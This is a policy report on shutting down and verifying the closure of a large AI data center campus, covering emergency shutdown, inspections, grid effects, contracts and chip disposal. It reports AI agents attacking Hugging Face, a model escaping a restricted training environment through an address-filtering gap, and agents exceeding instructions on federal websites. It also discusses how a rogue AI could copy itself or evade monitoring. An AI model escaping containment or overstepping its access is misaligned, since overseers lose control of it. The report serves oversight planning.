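Staff shut down backup power last because it protects everything else during the shutdown. Backup generators start automatically when the main supply fails, and their controls respond the same way to a deliberate disconnection. Staff therefore have to disable the automatic start before they open the main breakers. Batteries supply power for the seconds before the generators start, and they stay charged after disconnection, so they remain a shock and fire hazard.

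### Why cooling and storage go off late

Suppose 100 liters of water circulate through a rack and its nearby pipes, and the rack gives off 100 kilowatts of heat. If the pumps keep running but the equipment outside stops removing heat, the water warms by about 14 °C a minute:

100 kW ÷ (100 kg × 4.19 kJ per kg per °C) ≈ 0.24 °C per second

If the pumps stop too, only the small amount of water in the metal plates absorbs the heat, and the chips can overheat within seconds. Their sensors slow them down and then switch them off, so a cooling failure is more likely to crash jobs than to start a fire. Repeated overheating can still damage equipment that the owner may want to sell or restart.

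Chips stop producing heat as soon as they lose power, so the cooling pumps need to run for only minutes after the last server stops, until the water leaving the racks is as cool as the water entering them. Staff should also let the supply water warm toward room temperature, because without heat from the servers, moisture in the air can condense on cold pipes and drip onto circuit boards. Water left in the pipes can later freeze, corrode metal or grow bacteria, so staff have to drain it or keep treating and circulating it.

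To save time, a storage system reports data as saved while some of it is still in temporary memory, and it spreads each large file over many disks. If the power fails before all the data reaches the disks, they may hold only part of a file that the index lists as complete. Staff avoid this by stopping the servers that write data, waiting for the temporary memory to empty, and then shutting down the index and the disks in the order the manufacturer specifies. They should also export the records of who used the chips and when, because inspectors may need them.

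Some systems have to stay on as long as the equipment is in the building. Smoke detectors and fire pumps need power, as do the locks, alarms and cameras protecting servers and networks that cost $26 billion. Ventilation has to keep the air dry enough to prevent corrosion, but not so dry that static electricity can easily damage circuits when people handle them. In cold climates the building also needs some heat. A campus that is "off" will therefore still use electricity, which makes it harder to confirm its status from a meter.

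### Emergency shutdown

In an emergency, stopping quickly matters more than saving work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives two examples: a data center running a rogue AI, and an AI that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack. Notifying customers first would waste time in either case and might warn the attacker. Staff would cut the outside network and the power to the chips at the same time, losing any unsaved work. They would leave the cooling pumps on, and if possible the storage, since its logs could show investigators what the system did and whether it copied itself elsewhere.

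The lost work costs little by comparison. The campus costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or just under $1 million an hour. If the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt stop wastes at most an hour of training. A false alarm that idled the whole site for a day would cost about $23 million, plus any claims from customers. An operator that expects a real emergency to cause billions of dollars in damage can afford many false alarms.

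OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its own training runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company designed its monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. Up to an hour could pass between detection and pause. In that time the hypothetical campus could perform 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations at its theoretical peak, more than four times the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. An AI agent with internet access could also do a lot of damage in an hour. It would be safer to cut the outside connection automatically at the first alert and let staff decide whether to shut off the power.

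Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centers. It becomes much harder if the system has spread to personal computers or to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Investigators could try to trace it through internet addresses. Cloud companies, online banks and freelance work platforms could make it harder for the system to gain money and computing power by checking that their customers are real people. As last resorts, the paper suggests research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using cyberweapons. It leaves open whether any of these would work. These measures would also cut off hospitals and water systems, so it is worth accepting many false alarms to stop a system before it leaves the data center.

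The paper also recommends fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, because failures that an AI system starts there could continue after the system has been shut down.

### Two stops in 2026

OpenAI has stopped training twice this year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer while smaller runs continued, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

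The September halt followed two sets of problems. On September 20 an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in internet address filtering and escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours of that disclosure, according to Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected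 to pause again.

The halt lasted about six days. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, after tightening security and barring internet access during their training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. OpenAI had also stopped evaluating its most capable models. Neither Condon nor KSL mentions any interruption for customers or says that OpenAI switched off any chips.

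OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. OpenAI itself had decided when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to restart. The episode shows that a leading developer can interrupt its most important work at short notice, but under a binding halt someone else would make those decisions.

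In June, Anthropic had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a US export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after the models' release. It barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls for this purpose. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

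The order did not cover US citizens, but they lost access too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Willison (2026), a software developer, timed the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. At 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, the script received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, instead. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

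All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1 and to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms soon afterward, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Customers had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days. It came back with a new safety filter that, Anthropic acknowledges, blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

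The withdrawal was much milder than closing a cluster would be. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic still had chips to run it on. If the campus closes, every model on it stops, and customers have an alternative only if someone has prepared capacity elsewhere. The June order also shows that a narrow rule can have broad effects when the operator can't apply it narrowly. The same could happen under an order to stop training but keep essential services running, if an operator can't separate the two quickly enough.

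### Confirming that a site is off

Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was no longer available, but outsiders had no similar way to check that OpenAI had stopped training. A government enforcing a halt could not rely on a company's word. A complete shutdown is easier to confirm because it only requires checking whether the chips have power.

Inspectors can start with the utility's electricity meter. The campus draws about 1.4 gigawatts at full load, so the utility would notice at once if most of it were still running. Small loads are harder to rule out. If inspectors can estimate the power used by fire protection, security and ventilation only to within 1 percent of the peak, the uncertainty is 14 megawatts, enough to run about 12,400 H100-equivalents. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 hours. The utility's meter also doesn't measure power from turbines, generators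 or batteries on the site, so inspectors would need meters on those too.

Thermal images from satellites or aircraft can show whether a large building's outdoor cooling units are warm, and taking them doesn't require the owner's permission. But a satellite can photograph a site only when it passes over, clouds can block the view, and a few warm units could be cooling an office. Thermal images are therefore better for finding a campus that is mostly on than for proving that all of it is off. Barnett and colleagues propose satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a chip factory has closed. For data centers, they list inspections, on-site inspectors and tamper-resistant cameras.

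Inspectors can put seals on breakers, rack doors and power connections after staff have opened the circuits. A broken seal is evidence that someone has been there, but intact seals prove little about circuits the inspectors did not know existed. Seals also need regular checks because they do not raise an alarm unless connected to one.

Cameras can monitor a data center between inspectors' visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chips leave. Cameras can miss whatever is out of view, and they need a power supply and a connection that the owner can't interfere with. Someone also has to respond if the video feed cuts out.

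Physical inspection gives the strongest evidence, and governments could begin it without new technology. Inspectors walking along the rows could tell whether fans, lights and pumps are running. Confirming that the racks still contain their chips takes longer. If the owner has removed the chips from 67 of the campus's 6,700 racks, or 1 percent, inspectors who open 290 racks at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty rack. If chips are missing from only ten racks, inspectors must open about 1,730 for the same chance. Ten racks hold about 1,840 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere in just over six days.

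The count matters because confirming that a building has no power doesn't account for chips already removed from it. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. They also discuss chips that could show their location by how quickly they respond to servers in different parts of the world. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its response. A chip without power can't respond, so this kind of remote check would be little use at a closed site unless the reporting device had its own battery.

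How often inspectors need to check a cluster depends on how quickly its owner could restart it. If the equipment were still connected, the owner could break the training limit within minutes, so inspectors would need live readings from meters and cameras. They could visit less often if they had the owner remove parts that take weeks to replace, such as sections of the power supply.

### Buildings with several uses

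If part of a site has to stay on, inspectors can't confirm that AI training has stopped just by checking for power. Essential services on 5 percent of the campus would draw about 70 megawatts. A meter would show the same steady load whether those chips were running tools for doctors or training a model. At their theoretical peak, the chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four and a half hours. Ordinary servers for payments or hospital records add loads that change through the day. Hospitals and banks may also object to cameras or inspectors near machines that hold confidential records.

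Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify a job from its power use alone if a government tried to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record how known jobs behave and compare other jobs with them. An operator could also keep a register of every job and let inspectors rerun a sample in a data center that both sides trust. The inspectors would then check whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden run. No such data center exists yet, and operators may not want to reveal their code.

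Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. An operator could divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text of requests and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. According to the paper, this would take only small changes to existing technology and no access to code, although inspectors would need to be able to visit and monitor the site.

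Better still, the operator could move the essential services into one of the campus's ten or so buildings before the shutdown, then cut power to the rest. Inspectors would only need to look for signs of electricity in the buildings without power. They could save the slower and more intrusive checks for the one that stayed on.

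## Taking the load off the electricity grid

The hypothetical campus draws about 1.4 gigawatts at full load, and when it shuts down, power plants have to cut their output by the same amount. This is routine if the grid operator knows the timetable, but several campuses shutting down together without warning could cause blackouts. A longer-term problem is that somebody has to keep paying for the plants and lines that utilities have built for data centers.

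### Why a sudden loss of demand matters

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and the turbines in large power plants spin in step with it. If demand suddenly falls, the turbines still receive the same amount of steam or gas but meet less resistance, so they speed up and the frequency rises across the whole grid.

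The weight of the spinning machines slows the rise in frequency, an effect known as inertia. Control devices called governors then reduce the flow of steam or gas, and batteries can help by charging. According to the *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis* by Texas RE, which monitors grid reliability in Texas, the grid has about six seconds after a disturbance to stop the frequency from moving further, until the end of the first minute to steady it, and up to 15 minutes to bring it back to normal.

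Voltage rises too, but mainly near the lost load. Heavy power flows lower the voltage along a line, so grid companies use capacitor banks to raise it. When a large customer disconnects, the line carries less power but the capacitors stay on, so the voltage overshoots.

Small deviations in frequency or voltage are harmless, but larger ones can damage equipment. To prevent this, power plants and customers have protective devices that disconnect them when either goes outside a set range. The loss of one large block of demand can therefore cause further disconnections, as explained in *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) by ERCOT, which operates the grid that serves most of Texas.

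### The July 2024 event in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Within 82 seconds, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load had disconnected from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's large power grids, reconstructed the sequence in its *Incident Review*.

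The line's protection cleared the first fault in 42 milliseconds. Automatic switches at each end then tried to reconnect the line, since many faults disappear by themselves. This one was permanent, so every attempt caused another fault. Each switch tried three times, but their first attempts were simultaneous and caused only one fault, so there were six faults in total. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but during each one the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

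In a typical data center, batteries take over when the voltage dips, and the load returns to the grid once the voltage recovers. But some of the sites also had controls that count the dips and, after three in a minute, move the whole site to backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of load then left the grid and stayed off for hours. Some other sites had flywheels and diesel engines instead of batteries, and these sites also usually have to be reconnected by hand. No utility equipment disconnected any of the load.

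The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled back to 60 in about four minutes. The voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. Neither reading was dangerous, but the operators had not expected the loss of load. Planners have long prepared for a large power plant to fail, but they have done much less to prepare for so many customers disconnecting at once.

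Shutting down the campus abruptly would remove about as much load as this event did, so the eastern grid should be able to absorb it. The same grid has since had larger losses. In February 2025, a line fault took 1,800 megawatts of data center load off it, according to the trade publication Utility Dive's account of NERC's 2026 reliability report. The American Public Power Association adds that two such losses exceeded 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more exceeded 100.

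NERC also warns that sites can cause trouble on the grid if they reconnect too quickly. A temporary shutdown would therefore need a timetable for switching back on as well as off.

### The May 2026 alert

In September 2025 NERC recommended precautions to grid companies and asked what they were already doing. Most lacked adequate procedures for data centers and other computing loads. NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) records numerous unexpected disconnections since 2022 on both the eastern and Texas grids. NERC had also observed large oscillations in demand within seconds, which leave operators little or no time to react.

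On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, with seven "Essential Actions." The table pairs each action with its possible use in a shutdown.

| Essential Action | What grid companies should do | Use in a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Modeling | Collect each site's size, backup settings, ramp rates and type of work | Predict how a site will leave the grid |
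| 2. Studies | Find where the loss of several sites would break planning limits | Set the largest safe reduction |
| 3. Changes | Review a site again if it grows, changes settings or takes on different work | Keep the predictions current |
| 4. Commissioning | Test new sites, at full load and no load where possible | Show how the site behaves at zero |
| 5. Protection | Stop ordinary faults from cutting off customers, and help sites stay connected through them | Avoid accidental losses during the closure |
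| 6. Recording | Install devices that record a site's response to disturbances | Check each step afterward |
| 7. Communication | Set up direct contact and joint procedures with sites, and issue instructions | Tell sites when to reduce their load |

NERC required companies to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report their progress by August 3. It can't penalize them for failing to take the actions, even though its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes the actions as steps companies "must implement."

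The first action would also help a government choose which clusters to stop, because grid planners would ask each site how much of its work is AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. NERC's plan to register computing loads would give officials another list of sites, but a coarse one, because the draft rule covers only sites of 20 megawatts or more. At the campus's ratios, a 20-megawatt site would hold about 18,000 H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times the 16-chip threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

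PJM, which operates the grid in Northern Virginia and much of the surrounding region, lists three proposed binding standards in its *Compliance Update* (2026). One covers connection and modeling, another operating data and responses to operators' instructions, and the third protection and monitoring. NERC aimed to adopt its new standard in December 2026.

Texas has moved faster, and its utility commission approved a rule in July requiring large computing sites to stay connected through specified swings in voltage and frequency. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as August 1. Most existing sites are exempt. Industrial customers and a blockchain trade group had argued that ERCOT has no authority to impose such requirements on electricity customers. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), ERCOT replied that its legal duty to keep the grid reliable gives it that authority. A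 shutdown order could avoid this dispute by explicitly requiring sites to follow the grid operator's timetable.

### How far the frequency would move

Engineers describe a grid's frequency response as the number of megawatts it takes to move the frequency by 0.1 Hz. The change after a sudden loss is roughly:

Change in Hz ≈ 0.1 × (lost load in MW ÷ frequency response in MW per 0.1 Hz)

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports that the eastern grid's average response in 2024 was 2,104 megawatts per 0.1 Hz when the frequency change was largest and 2,673 once the frequency had steadied. Texas RE's averages for 2025 are 1,043 and 2,127. Losing 1 gigawatt of demand in Texas would therefore raise the frequency by about 0.1 × (1,000 ÷ 1,043), or 0.096 Hz, at the peak.

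| Sudden loss | Eastern grid, peak | Eastern grid, steadied | Texas grid, peak | Texas grid, steadied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 60.05 Hz | 60.04 Hz | 60.10 Hz | 60.05 Hz |
| 5 GW | 60.24 Hz | 60.19 Hz | 60.48 Hz | 60.24 Hz |
| One 125 MW step | 60.006 Hz | 60.005 Hz | 60.012 Hz | 60.006 Hz |

The formula predicts a peak of 60.07 Hz for a loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand in the East. The actual peak in July 2024 was 60.047 Hz, partly because the load did not all disconnect at once. The estimate is rough but of the right size. It is less reliable for a loss of 5 gigawatts, because the published averages come mostly from smaller losses of generation. After a loss of demand, plants have to reduce their output instead of raising it, and some may already be near their minimum.

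Texas has the greater problem because its grid is smaller. According to ERCOT (2026), the grid can lose up to 3,200 megawatts of load before risking frequency instability. At the average frequency response for 2025, that loss would raise the frequency only to about 60.31 Hz. But in the weakest Texas event of 2024, the response was just 504 megawatts per 0.1 Hz, and at that rate the same loss would raise the frequency above 60.6 Hz. According to its *FAQ* (2025), ERCOT's analysis considered the grid's inertia and how much generators can reduce their output.

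A loss above the limit is becoming plausible even without a shutdown order. In *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, Cheng (2026) identified four groups of large Texas customers that a single fault could disconnect. At full approved size, each group could drop about 5,400 to 6,000 megawatts of demand. None was operating above 3,200 megawatts in May 2026, and ERCOT planned to monitor all four.

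Shutting down in stages removes most of the danger. If sites with a total load of 5 gigawatts followed the ten-hour shutdown described earlier for the campus, they could reduce their load in 40 steps of 125 megawatts, one every 15 minutes. Each step would raise the Texas frequency by about 0.012 Hz, a quarter of the rise in Virginia. In 2025, Texas took an average of five minutes to recover from losses of generation, so the frequency should return to normal well before the next step. Between steps, operators could switch off capacitor banks and tell power plants to reduce output.

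Each step also has to be small enough that the grid could withstand a fault at the same moment. If a fault could disconnect 3,000 megawatts of load in Texas, a simultaneous 125-megawatt step would keep the total under the limit, but a 1,000-megawatt step would not. As the closure proceeds, a fault would disconnect less load, so operators could allow larger steps.

A halt to training could disturb the grid even if every site keeps its power on. Chips use much less electricity when idle, so ending a large run cuts a site's demand within seconds. If five campuses in Texas halved their demand at once, total demand would fall by 3.5 gigawatts, more than ERCOT's limit for a sudden loss. The order in which staff shut down jobs and equipment inside a building would not prevent this if every site started at the same minute. Officials could stagger the sites' starting times over the first hour. In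 that hour, the last campus to stop could perform less than 1 percent of the computation used to train Grok 4.

In an emergency, staff might not have an hour. Shutting down one campus abruptly should be safe on either grid, at least under normal conditions. If several campuses in Texas had to shut down, staff could cut all outside network connections immediately and then turn off the chips site by site, starting with the most dangerous.

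### Plants, lines and turbines without a customer

Over the following months, the grid would have more equipment than it needs, with the excess depending on the scope of the order. Epoch AI's database implies about 34 gigawatts of IT power worldwide. If three-quarters of it is in the United States, closing all the US sites would free about 36 gigawatts at peak, including cooling and losses. That is around 3 percent of the 1,087 gigawatts of summer capacity NERC counted across North America in 2024. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, the amount freed could be anywhere from 21 to 55 gigawatts.

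A surplus of 3 percent would be manageable if it were spread evenly, but data centers cluster in a few places. The substation and lines that serve a campus have little value to customers 200 miles away. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a nonprofit, told Utility Dive that an abandoned site could leave as much as a gigawatt of connection capacity unused, with no obvious new user. A factory might use part of it, but few factories need that much.

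Power plants have a wider market because the grid can carry their output to other customers. Plants with low running costs would probably keep operating, while older and more expensive ones would run less or close. NERC expects most large coal units, many of them over 40 years old, to retire relatively soon anyway. Freed capacity could also replenish shrinking reserves. By NERC's weighted measure, conventional plants were unexpectedly out of service 9.2 percent of the time in 2025, compared with a historical norm of 7 to 8 percent.

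Arun expects utilities to drop unfinished gas plants from their long-term plans if data centers stop paying for them. He thinks solar farms and batteries would mostly stay, because they are cheaper and other demand is still growing. Gas turbines currently take years to obtain, so the first companies to sell their orders might find buyers easily. But a general shutdown would remove many of those buyers at once, and the last sellers could face large losses.

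Some of these plants may never have had a real customer. In July 2025, American Electric Power's Ohio utility began charging $10,000 to $100,000 to study each request for a large connection. It says its forecast of large loads then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks even the lower figure is inflated. In Texas, ERCOT had requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large loads by 2030, over four times the grid's current peak demand. A utility that built for such forecasts could be left with idle plants even if no government ordered a halt.

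Sites that make their own power raise different problems. If a campus has no grid connection and runs entirely on its own turbines, staff can turn down the chips and turbines together without affecting other electricity users. The owner then has to sell the turbines, move them or find a way to connect them to the grid. If the campus sits beside a power plant that also supplies the grid, the plant must cut production when the chips stop unless the outgoing lines can carry the extra power and the connection agreement allows the owner to export it. Some agreements forbid such exports, and NERC wants grid companies to test the safeguards that prevent them. An air permit written for a site's own use might also have to change before its turbines could supply the grid.

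### Who pays under a large-load tariff

A utility stops paying for fuel when a plant stops running, but it still has to recover the cost of building plants and lines, normally from customers over decades. If a data center leaves early, the remaining customers or the utility's shareholders have to cover its share, unless the data center's contract requires it to pay.

Large-load tariffs are standard contracts meant to prevent this. A minimum charge makes the customer pay for a set share of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses none. A minimum term sets how many years the customer must pay that charge. If the customer leaves before then, an exit fee makes some or all of the remaining payments due as a lump sum. Collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, covers the utility if the customer can't pay. Enverus Intelligence Research counted three dozen utilities with new tariffs of this kind,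 according to Utility Dive.

Virginia's regulator approved new contract terms for Dominion Energy's large customers in November 2025. From January 1, 2027, customers over 25 megawatts must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because a utility can send a plant's power to other customers more easily than it can move a substation. These terms would not bind a site that closed before 2027.

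Ohio's $100,000 study charge works at an earlier stage, by discouraging developers from asking several utilities to plan for the same project. Once a line is built, only a long contract with secure payments can repay the utility, because the charge would cover little of the cost.

### What the campus would owe

Suppose the campus has a contract on Dominion's terms and reserves 1.4 gigawatts, or 1.4 million kilowatts. Assume also that a month's capacity costs $10 per kilowatt for transmission and distribution, and another $10 for generation. These are round numbers for illustration, not Dominion's rates. The yearly minimum is then:

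- Transmission and distribution: 1.4 million × $10 × 12 × 0.85 ≈ $143 million
- Generation: 1.4 million × $10 × 12 × 0.60 ≈ $101 million

The total is $244 million a year. If the exit fee equals all the minimum charges left on the contract, the bill depends on when the owner leaves. The last column shows the value of those future payments at the time of leaving, discounted at 7 percent.

| Owner leaves after | Years left | Minimum charges left | Value as a lump sum |
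|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11 | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 7 years | 7 | $1.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 12 years | 2 | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion |

Doubling the assumed rates would double every amount, but the bill after three years would still be about 14 percent of the campus's $38 billion construction cost. A hyperscaler could pay that, but a neocloud might not be able to, because the shutdown order would cut off its income while its debts remained. Arun considers neoclouds the companies most at risk in a downturn. If the utility held collateral worth two years of minimum charges, a bankruptcy after three years would leave about $2.2 billion uncovered.

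An owner could also argue that a government order excuses it from the contract, as it might with its other agreements. Regulators could settle this in advance by stating in the tariff that the minimum charges still apply after a compulsory closure. They might also reduce the fee when another customer takes over the capacity, since the utility would otherwise collect twice for the same equipment.

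### Lower prices or higher bills

A shutdown could benefit households by lowering wholesale electricity prices. In regions with a wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs generally sets the price for all of them. When demand falls, the operator can leave the most expensive plants off, which lowers the price of all the electricity sold. Prices would fall most where data centers had pushed the grid close to its limits.

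But the same households may have to cover the fixed costs. At the rates assumed above, the campus would have paid $336 million a year for all the capacity it reserved. After it leaves, the minimum charges bring in $244 million a year, so the utility is short $92 million a year until it finds another customer. Spread over 2 million households, that is $46 a year each. If the owner goes bankrupt and there is no collateral, the cost rises to $168 a year each.

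For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the price of electricity would have to fall by about 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to offset the smaller charge, and by 1.7 cents to offset the larger one. The smaller fall seems possible where supply is tight. The larger would be about a fifth of the 8.34 cents that Epoch AI assumes a data center pays in its model, which is a lot to expect from closing one campus.

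The gains and the costs also reach different people. A lower wholesale price benefits everyone in a market region, including people hundreds of miles from the nearest data center. The cost of an unused substation or line is more likely to fall on customers of the utility that built it. Who pays for an idle power plant depends on who owns it. If an independent company built the plant to sell into the market, its investors take the loss. If the local utility owns it, regulators decide how much of the cost is added to customers' bills.

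Small utilities could be hit hardest. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expects data centers to account for more than 95 percent of its energy sales by 2032. If they all closed, any fixed cost spread evenly over its sales would be about 20 times as high per remaining kilowatt-hour. The cooperative buys its electricity instead of owning power plants, which limits the damage, but its customers own it, so there are no outside shareholders to absorb a loss. In late 2025, Dominion was in talks to buy the cooperative, and a sale would spread the risk over many more people.

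Regulators can reduce the cost most easily before the money is spent. On the day of a shutdown order, they could tell utilities to pause construction of plants and lines meant mainly for the affected sites, then review which ones other customers still need. They could also demand collateral from existing customers while they still have income. Neither step would help with equipment already in service. For that equipment, the site owner's contract and ability to pay would largely determine what households owe.

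## Storing, converting or destroying the chips, and reusing the sites

After the hypothetical campus shuts down, its owner still has about 485,000 chips that could train another model. The owner could store them, use them for permitted work, sell them or destroy them.

### Four fates for the hardware

| Fate | Time needed | Cost to the owner | Reversible? | Risk of banned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
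| Mothballing | Days | Lost revenue and value | Yes | High unless someone else controls the restart |
| Monitored inference or science | Weeks to months | Lower revenue, plus inspections | Yes | Moderate, because the chips stay on |
| Resale | Months | Depends on how many owners sell | Rarely | High unless every buyer accepts monitoring |
| Destruction | Two or three months | All the resale value | No | None from those chips |

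Storing the chips makes sense if a halt lasts months. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a halt lasting decades. Few owners would want to restart chips that old, so storing them would only delay their destruction and give thieves more time to steal them.

Monitored inference keeps some revenue coming in. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. None of this would help if the existing models were dangerous. In that case, Barnett and colleagues note, governments would need to focus on inference instead of training.

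Slow links between groups of chips, one of the safeguards against hidden training, may become less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens (fragments of text) would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventeenth of the draft's limit, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Slow links are therefore still useful against the largest runs, but inspectors shouldn't rely on them alone.

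Scientific computing could use only a small part of the campus. El Capitan, the fastest US supercomputer in 2025, uses about 30 megawatts, so the campus could power more than 30 such machines. Many scientific programs also need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do much more slowly than the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI.

Resale is the hardest option to police. Each of the campus's chips is equivalent to about 2.6 H100s, so a buyer could own six and stay below the draft's threshold of 16 H100 equivalents. An owner could in theory split the campus into about 81,000 lots that nobody would have to monitor. To prevent this, a government could allow sales only to registered sites.

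### What idle chips cost

The $26 billion for servers and networks comes to about $54,000 per chip, much of it for the chip itself. According to *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Kumar, 2026), a single Nvidia Blackwell chip could cost as much as a new Tesla Model 3. The yearly loss depends on how long the equipment would have stayed useful.

| Useful life | Loss per year | Loss per day | Loss per chip per year |
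|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $8.7 billion | $24 million | $17,900 |
| 5 years | $5.2 billion | $14 million | $10,700 |
| 7 years | $3.7 billion | $10 million | $7,700 |

These figures spread the purchase price evenly and leave out interest, which at 7 percent would add about $1.8 billion in the first year. Storage is cheap by comparison. The 14 megawatts of electricity needed for fire protection, security and ventilation would cost about $10 million a year at Epoch AI's electricity price. With staff, insurance and repairs, the total might be $100 million a year.

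An owner deciding whether to sell should compare what the chips would sell for today with what they would be worth after the halt, and ignore the purchase price, which is already spent. Suppose the equipment is two years into a five-year life. In a normal market it might sell for 60 percent of its purchase price, or $15.6 billion, and lose another $5.2 billion in value each year.

A halt would lead many owners to sell their chips at once. Inference already accounts for two-thirds of AI workloads, according to a maker of inference servers quoted in Knight (2026), *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*. If the chips handling the other third moved to inference, the supply of inference chips would rise by half. The price would then fall by a third if each 1 percent price cut raised demand by 1 percent, and by more than half if it raised demand by only 0.5 percent.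 The last row assumes that after a general closure only a few permitted sites would still buy chips, at 5 percent of the original price.

| Market | Sale value today | Longest halt worth waiting out |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt, demand responds well | $10.4 billion | 10 months |
| Training halt, demand responds weakly | $6.9 billion | 18 months |
| General closure | $1.3 billion | 32 months |

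The last column assumes that the owner knows when the halt will end, can then use or sell the chips at their normal value, pays $100 million a year for storage and discounts future money at 7 percent. An owner who was unsure of the end date would have more reason to sell earlier.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026), in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, describe severe bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. These could support resale prices, because buyers who can't get new chips might take those no longer needed for training. If the halt also stopped chip production, stored chips would lose value more slowly because no newer generation would make them obsolete.

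### China's ban on bitcoin mining

The closest precedent for closing a computing industry is China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, in which computers race to solve puzzles and earn new coins. The central government announced a crackdown in May, and provinces ordered mines to close over the next few weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the world's mining capacity before and after the crackdown.

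| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

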